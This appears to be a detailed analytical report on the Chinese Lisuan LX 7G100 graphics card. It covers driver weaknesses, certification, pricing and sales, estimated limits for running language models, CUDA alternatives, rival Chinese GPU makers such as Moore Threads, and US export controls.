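There is good evidence that software slows the card. It does much better in 3DMark than in games, and a driver team can tune a few fixed scenes far more easily than thousands of changing ones. The gap with competing cards also varies between games, and Notebookcheck reports that those cards were two to three times as fast in poorly supported titles. Lisuan acknowledged slow shader compilation in *Hogwarts Legacy* and *Monster Hunter Wilds* in its update notes.

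The evidence for scheduling and memory problems is weaker. Testers saw stuttering and uneven gaps between frames, but a fault in any of the driver's three jobs could cause that. TweakTown's *Lisuan LX7G100 GPU achieves playable FPS* reports that the card ran *Cyberpunk 2077* at 32.8 fps, *Red Dead Redemption 2* at 39 and *Forza Horizon 5* at 62.5 in a PC with an eight-core processor from the Chinese company Zhaoxin. Chaowanke measured 88 fps in *Cyberpunk 2077* with a much faster processor. The difference would fit a driver that puts a heavy load on the processor, but the two tests may have used different settings, and a slow processor limits any graphics card to some extent.

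The hardware may also be at fault. The chip could have too little cache, the small, fast memory that reduces trips to main memory, or its units could be slow at operations that games use and the benchmarks do not. This is conjecture, but the cause matters to buyers because Lisuan can rewrite a driver after a sale but cannot change the chip. A profiler, which records what each part of the chip is doing, would help separate hardware problems from driver problems.

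Intel's Arc cards give a rough guide to how much driver updates alone can improve performance. They launched in 2022 with poor support for older games, and Intel later reported an average gain of about 19% in DirectX 11 games from driver work. Lisuan would need a gain of more than 120% to match the RTX 4060 in PC Games Hardware's tests. Lisuan's drivers started out weaker than Intel's, so larger gains are possible, but software is unlikely to close the whole gap.

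### Microsoft's certificate and the graphics standards

Microsoft certified Lisuan's Windows driver on 24 April 2026, according to a user-written product description on iFixit. The certificate, known as WHQL, shows that a driver has passed Microsoft's tests of installation, stability and compatibility with Windows. The tests don't measure speed or check whether a particular game runs properly.

iFixit calls Lisuan the fourth chip maker in the world to earn the certificate. That can only be true of companies now selling desktop graphics cards, since others, including the founders' old employer S3, had certified drivers long before. The certificate is still useful to Lisuan. Companies and public bodies often refuse to install uncertified drivers, and they are potential buyers of the professional cards.

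The card supports DirectX 12, Vulkan 1.3 and OpenGL 4.6 for graphics, and OpenCL 3.0 for computation. In principle, these cover nearly all current PC games. iFixit also lists DirectX 12 Ultimate, a Microsoft standard that the card cannot meet without ray tracing. The standard also requires mesh shaders (a newer way of handling triangles), variable-rate shading (which spends less work on areas where detail matters little) and sampler feedback (which reports which textures a game needs).

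Some games now list ray-tracing hardware as a minimum requirement, including *Indiana Jones and the Great Circle* and *Doom: The Dark Ages*, both in Andermahr's selection. A driver can run ray tracing on the ordinary cores of a card that lacks this hardware, as Nvidia's does for some older cards, but this is slow. On a card that already runs newer games poorly, these games would hardly be playable.

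### Driver faults and updates

Because its drivers were still in development, Lisuan published a guide to the best settings and graphics standard for each of 40 popular games, according to Tech4Gamers' *The Chinese Lisuan LX 7G100 Shipment Gets Sold Out*. Owners of Nvidia or AMD cards rarely need such a guide. Early testers also found that the control panel was almost empty and that overclocking settings disappeared whenever the computer restarted.

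The first driver update followed in mid-June. MyDrivers (快科技), in *100％纯国产自研！砺算LX 7G100显卡驱动首次更新* (2026), lists its 33 changes. Only seven concerned speed, with faster shader compilation in two games and better performance in parts of five others, including *Black Myth: Wukong* and *Valorant*. Another 17 fixed games that crashed, flickered, rendered incorrectly or did not start. The other nine dealt with problems in Windows and everyday software, such as crashes when Edge played video and white screens after the computer woke from hibernation.

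Lisuan published a list of seven games that did not start and another seven with faults, mostly visual ones. The faulty games included *StarCraft II*, *Borderlands 4* and *Assassin's Creed Odyssey*. Few graphics companies are this open about their failures. Reviewers praised the card's compatibility, which Notebookcheck describes as the biggest improvement over older Chinese GPUs. Most modern games did start, but *Apex Legends* and *Battlefield 6*, two of the best-known shooters, did not.

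Lisuan issues certified drivers for daily use and "Pilot" versions for people who want the newest changes. The June update was a Pilot version, so owners who wanted its fixes had to give up the certified driver, at least at first. Version 30.0.2260.896, which MyDrivers' *国产纯自研GPU一个月狂更125项！砺算LX 7G100首日适配《影之刃零》* (2026) reported on 2 November, was also a Pilot version. It contained 58 changes, bringing the total within a month to 125, and supported the Chinese action game *Phantom Blade Zero* from the day the game launched.

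The pace of driver work has clearly increased since the summer, but the number of changes does not measure how much faster the card has become. No reviewer appears to have published the test needed to measure this, which would run the same games on the same computer with an early and a late driver. Lisuan does not appear to have replied publicly to the German reviews. A Polish review, PurePC's *Test chińskiej karty graficznej Lisuan LX 7G100* (2026), appeared on 3 December, a month after the November driver. It compares the card with "older and weaker" models from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, whereas Lisuan advertised it as a rival to the RTX 4060.

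### Power, price and sales

The LX 7G100 is rated for up to 225 watts, nearly twice the RTX 4060's 115. If both cards drew their maximum power, the Lisuan card would use more than four times as much energy per frame in PC Games Hardware's tests. The real difference may be smaller, because a chip whose units often sit idle tends to draw less than its maximum.

The Founders Edition costs 3,299 yuan, or about US$485. Greenbaum (2026), in *China's Own Graphics Cards Simply Can't Compete With New Nvidia GPUs*, compares this with the American prices of the RTX 5060 and AMD's RX 9060 XT, whose cheapest versions both launched at $299. The plain retail card costs 2,688 yuan, or about $395 at the same exchange rate. Chinese prices include 13% sales tax and American list prices do not, so the fairer comparison is the pre-tax price of about $350. The card has a third of the RTX 5060's speed, so the buyer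 pays about three and a half times as much per frame. Rising memory prices have made Nvidia's cards more expensive in 2026, which narrows the gap somewhat.

Sales seem to have been small. Particle.news' *Lisuan's LX 7G100 Launches With WHQL but Lags Nvidia and AMD* puts the Founders Edition at 1,000 cards. If that is right, the 30,000 reservations outnumbered the cards 30 to 1, but reserving took one click and did not commit anyone to buy. A thousand cards would bring in 3.3 million yuan, while Lisuan was losing roughly 19 million a month.

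The retail version was a better test of demand because buyers did not need a reservation. Three days after it went on sale on 17 July, the shop's counter showed 79 sold, with more ready to ship, Xuehua reported. These figures cover only three days at one online shop, and some players were waiting for longer tests before deciding. Most early buyers said they wanted to support Chinese graphics cards. Some compared the card to an RTX 4070, which is faster than the RTX 4060, but no published test supports that comparison.

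## The 7G100 as an AI chip, and Lisuan among Chinese GPU makers

The 7G100's poor results in games do not show how well it would run an AI model. A language model repeats a few kinds of calculation, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, so a small software team has much less to tune than it does for thousands of games. Performance therefore depends more on the chip's memory and arithmetic speed, which on paper are respectable for a mid-priced card.

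### What Lisuan offers for AI

Lisuan has advertised AI as a use for the chip since the 2025 launch, when Tom's Hardware listed the 24 GB card as "Professional/AI". In *Lisuan Debuts Its New Gaming “Lisuan Extreme” Graphics Card*, Mujtaba reports that in March 2026 the company aimed its LX professional cards at AI users as well as designers. Mujtaba lists compatible processors from Intel, AMD and four Chinese companies, and operating systems including Windows, Ubuntu and the Chinese UOS, but no AI frameworks, the software developers use to build and run models (such as PyTorch). iFixit says the cards support "AI models" but names none.

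The chip handles 16-bit floating-point numbers and 8-bit integers as well as 32-bit numbers. The smaller formats save memory and time, usually with little loss of quality. Wccftech's *China’s Most Capable Gaming GPU, the Lisuan G100, Now Also Supports INT8* calls the chip "ideal" for AI because of its 8-bit support, but that support doesn't show how fast the chip does the calculations. Nvidia's cards have tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. An RTX 4090 uses them to reach 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to a Tsinghua University lecture on low-precision inference. If the 7G100 runs 8-bit numbers at four times its 32-bit rate, it would reach about 98 trillion, roughly a seventh as many.

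Dosilicon lists "AI PCs", computers that run AI models themselves, among the chip's uses, but not large AI clusters. Even Lisuan's server card, the LX Ultra, seems built for remote desktops and cloud gaming. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU-maker Lisuan flaunts new design details for its LX 7G100* reports that it can encode eight high-definition video streams at once and decode 16, which suits those uses.

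A successor is in development, but Lisuan has given no date or specifications. When an investor asked in September 2025 about a second chip, the "7G200", Dosilicon replied that planning and design work on a new product had begun. It also said Lisuan's chips did not currently use chiplets, small pieces of silicon joined in one package to overcome the limits of a single chip. In late May 2026 investors asked whether Lisuan would make a GPU for general computing, the type that data centres use for AI. Dosilicon answered only that Lisuan would develop products according to demand and its own strengths.

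No reviewer appears to have published a measured AI result for any Lisuan card. The closest is the 2025 Geekbench OpenCL score, which does not involve a language model.

### How fast it could run a language model

The published specifications do allow an estimate of the upper limit. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token the chip has to read nearly all of the model's parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training. A model with 7 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 7 GB, so the memory bandwidth sets a ceiling:

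432 GB per second ÷ 7 GB per token ≈ 62 tokens per second

The real speed would be lower, because the chip must also read cached data from the conversation so far, and no software uses all the bandwidth. But even 15 tokens per second is faster than most people read. Storing each parameter in four bits would halve the model's size and double the ceiling to about 123 tokens per second. The 7G100 has no listed 4-bit format, but software can expand the numbers to a supported format after reading them.

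The chip can process many tokens of a user's prompt together, so it reads the parameters far less often than when it writes a reply, and arithmetic becomes the limit. Each token needs about two operations per parameter, so a 4,000-token prompt, several pages of text, takes 56 trillion operations. That is 2.3 seconds at the chip's 32-bit peak, and it would be about nine seconds at a quarter of the peak.

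Memory size determines which models fit on a card. The 12 GB gaming card has room for the 7-billion-parameter model and a long conversation. On the sales page for its 32 GB card, AMD lists the memory needs of four popular models, ranging from 17 GB for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to 28 GB for a 32-billion-parameter language model at six bits. None would fit on Lisuan's gaming card, and the two language models would not fit on its 24 GB cards either. AMD had an obvious reason to choose examples that need a lot of memory, and more heavily compressed versions of the two language models would fit on a 24 GB card.

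### Why it does not suit large-scale AI

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with less computing power than its best chips so that it could meet US export limits. The H20 is still far better for AI than the 7G100.

| | LX 7G100 | LX Pro | Nvidia H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 12 GB | 24 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 432 GB/s | 432 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| Connection to other chips, both directions | About 64 GB/s | About 64 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
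| Ceiling for a 7 GB model | 62 tokens/s | 62 tokens/s | 571 tokens/s |

The largest models do not fit on one chip, so the speed of the connection between chips matters. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 28 LX Pro cards, with almost no space left for users' conversations, while a standard server with eight H20s holds them comfortably. The chips have to exchange results at every layer of the model, which H20s do over NVLink, Nvidia's dedicated connection. Lisuan advertises nothing similar, so its cards would have to use the computer's ordinary PCIe slots, at about a fourteenth of NVLink's speed.

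Training is harder still. The chip has to store each parameter and its recent corrections, which usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about 112 GB, nearly five times the memory of Lisuan's largest card. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, also need an enormous amount of arithmetic. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would occupy about 32,000 of Lisuan's cards for a year if each sustained 40% of its 32-bit peak. If the cards ran twice as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, half as many would be enough, but they would still spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

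### CUDA and the ways round it

CUDA is Nvidia's software for running general calculations on its GPUs. It now includes a programming language, a compiler and libraries of optimized AI routines, and developers have built on it since its release in 2007. A program written for CUDA needs extra work to run on another company's chip, so a Chinese buyer who leaves Nvidia may have to rewrite software as well as replace hardware.

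Nvidia's rivals AMD and Moore Threads have tools that convert a CUDA program's source code into their own versions of the language, and the open-source project ZLUDA tries to run compiled CUDA programs unchanged on other GPUs. Translation saves a lot of rewriting, but the new chip still needs its own fast routines, and Nvidia's licence restricts some translation methods. Lisuan has not announced a translation tool.

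Open standards are a better prospect for Lisuan, because the 7G100 already supports OpenCL and Vulkan. The popular program llama.cpp, which runs language models on home computers, has a Vulkan version, and Microsoft's DirectML can run AI models on DirectX 12 cards. Either might work on the 7G100 with little effort from Lisuan, although driver support for a standard doesn't guarantee good performance.

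Professional users would want support for the main frameworks themselves. To provide it, a chipmaker has to adapt PyTorch, and programs such as vLLM and SGLang that serve models to many users, then keep up with each new release. Huawei and Moore Threads both do this. vLLM and SGLang officially support Moore Threads' chips, according to Eastmoney's *国产GPU巨头宣布：扭亏！营收暴增超1700%* (2026), and Moore Threads adapts its software to new models from DeepSeek, Kimi and others on the day of release. Lisuan has announced no equivalent. Dosilicon has said only that Lisuan aims for "seamless" compatibility with outside software.

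### What the other Chinese companies sell and earn

Most of China's larger GPU and AI-chip companies earn their money in data centres. The 2026 figures below come from Eastmoney's reports of company results. The 2024 figures come from annual reports and listing documents and are well out of date after two years of rapid growth.

| Company | Main products | Revenue (yuan) | Net result (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
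| Huawei | Ascend AI accelerators | Not published separately | – |
| Cambricon | AI accelerators | 9.53 billion (Jan–Sept 2026) | 3.72 billion profit |
| Moore Threads | AI and graphics | 3.29 billion (Jan–Sept 2026) | 38 million profit |
| Enflame | Data-centre AI | 2.33 billion (Jan–Sept 2026) | 754 million loss |
| MetaX | Data-centre AI | 743 million (2024) | Loss |
| Iluvatar | Data-centre AI | 540 million (2024) | Loss |
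| Jingjia | Government and military graphics | 466 million (2024) | Loss |
| Biren | Data-centre AI | 337 million (2024) | Loss |
| Lisuan | Gaming and professional graphics | Not published | About 116 million loss (Jan–June 2026, estimate) |

Huawei is the strongest of these companies in AI hardware and connects hundreds of its Ascend chips into a single system. Other companies are following its approach. Chen (2026) reported in *12位AI芯片高管复盘WAIC* that at a large AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, nearly every data-centre chip company showed a "supernode", a group of tightly linked chips that works like one large processor. The market for chips that run AI on personal devices, which is the closest to Lisuan's, still had no hit product.

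Enflame's growth depends heavily on one customer, the internet company Tencent, according to Li (2026), in *China GPU race, Part 1*. But Eastmoney's *燧原科技第三季度营收同比增长近4倍，单季亏损持续收窄* (2026) reports that customers had paid Enflame 6.39 billion yuan in advance by the end of September. At a company event in October, Iluvatar demonstrated its newest chip against Nvidia's H200, which is much stronger than the H20. Leiphone's *天数智芯天垓300实测对标H200，国产GPU接下来拼什么？* says the chip matched the H200 in the tests shown there, though a company's own demonstration is weaker evidence than an independent trial.

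Investors have valued data-centre chipmakers highly. Enflame listed in September 2026, after Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren. TMTPost's *国产GPU“四小龙”齐聚资本市场* (2026) put the four companies' combined value at 613 billion yuan, nearly 150 times Lisuan's valuation after its 2025 round. Smaller companies are also raising money. Denglin will use its Hong Kong listing to fund its next GPU, according to Peddie's *Denglin raises capital for AI expansion* (2026).

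### Lisuan and Moore Threads

Moore Threads is the closest comparison because it also sells gaming cards. Zhang Jianzhong, who had run Nvidia's business in China, founded it in 2020, a year before Lisuan began. Its MTT S80 gaming card has 16 GB of memory and a theoretical peak of 14.7 TFLOPS, against 24.6 for the 7G100. Vorobyov suggests that the S80 is about as fast as a GTX 1650. If so, the 7G100 is only modestly faster than the S80 in games, based on PC Games Hardware's results.

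Moore Threads now has far more resources than Lisuan. It spent 570 million yuan on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, more than Lisuan raised in its 2025 funding round. Its revenue that quarter was 1.55 billion yuan, almost 19 times as much as a year earlier, and it made a profit of 49 million. Its results for the first nine months imply a loss of about 12 million in the first half. AI chips, led by the MTT S5000, produced most of the revenue growth, and the company plans a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with JD.com's cloud business.

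Some of that money is going back into gaming. Moore Threads plans to present a new gaming GPU, Lushan, at its developer conference in Beijing on 29 and 30 December 2026. A product manager has claimed that it will have more memory than any other consumer card (Downing, 2026, *Moore Threads' next 'Lushan' gaming GPU could pack a record 64GB*). The company also promises up to 15 times the S80's speed in big-budget games and 50 times in ray tracing, according to TechSpot's *Moore Threads teases gaming GPU with up to 64GB of VRAM* (2026).

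A card fifteen times as fast as a GTX 1650 would match or beat Nvidia's fastest gaming card, so the figure probably comes from favourable games or relies on frame generation. Lisuan still has reason to worry, because even with a third of the promised gain, Lushan would be about four times as fast as the 7G100 on PC Games Hardware's figures, and it would have ray tracing. A 64 GB version could also run language models that do not fit on any Lisuan card.

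### Export limits and pressure to buy Chinese

US policy on Nvidia's sales to China has changed several times. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, and that summer it agreed to grant licences in return for a share of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications for the H200 case by case and limited the volume. The newer Blackwell data-centre chips did not qualify.

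Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Beijing has also pushed companies towards domestic chips. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a card Nvidia made for China. Two months later, Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use domestic AI chips. These measures create demand for chips from Huawei, Moore Threads and Enflame, but very little for Lisuan, which has no data-centre AI chip.

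Lisuan gains more from the government's long campaign to replace foreign technology in its own offices. Agencies have been moving to computers with Chinese processors and operating systems, and Lisuan's professional cards support several of each. Since January 2026, government buyers have also given products made in China a 20% price advantage when evaluating bids. A card assembled in China might qualify even if TSMC makes its chip, but the detailed rules for each type of product are not out yet. Jingjia, another Chinese GPU maker, has served the government market for years.

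Lisuan has no such protection in gaming, because Nvidia can sell its mid-priced cards in China. The 16 GB version of the RTX 5060 Ti has slightly more bandwidth than the 7G100 and more memory than Lisuan's gaming card, and it supports CUDA. It is the better choice for running a small model at home, unless the buyer specifically wants a Chinese card.

### How much Lisuan matters to AI self-sufficiency

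The best argument for Lisuan's importance is that its engineers are among the few in China who have designed a complete graphics chip and written a Windows driver for it. Much of that work carries over to AI, including compilers, memory management and scheduling thousands of calculations at once. If the architecture is as independent as Lisuan says, China also has another design that no foreign licensor can withdraw. And if AI moves from data centres to personal computers, a cheap domestic card with 12 or 24 GB of memory could be useful to schools, hospitals and government offices, which may prefer running a small model on their own machines to sending private documents to a cloud service.

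Each part of this argument has a weakness. Moore Threads employs engineers with the same skills and can afford far more of them. An independent design helps little if the company depends on a foundry that must follow US rules. Local AI also needs software that works on the first day, and Lisuan has not shown any. Lisuan loses about 19 million yuan a month, so it can hardly afford a separate AI software team while its graphics drivers still need so much work.

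Lisuan currently adds little to China's supply of AI chips. China is short of chips for training and serving large models, and the 7G100 cannot relieve that shortage in any quantity. Lisuan could improve its position at little expense by publishing tokens-per-second results for a few common models, along with the software to reproduce them. A 24 GB card that ran those models reliably would give offices a reason to buy it besides games.
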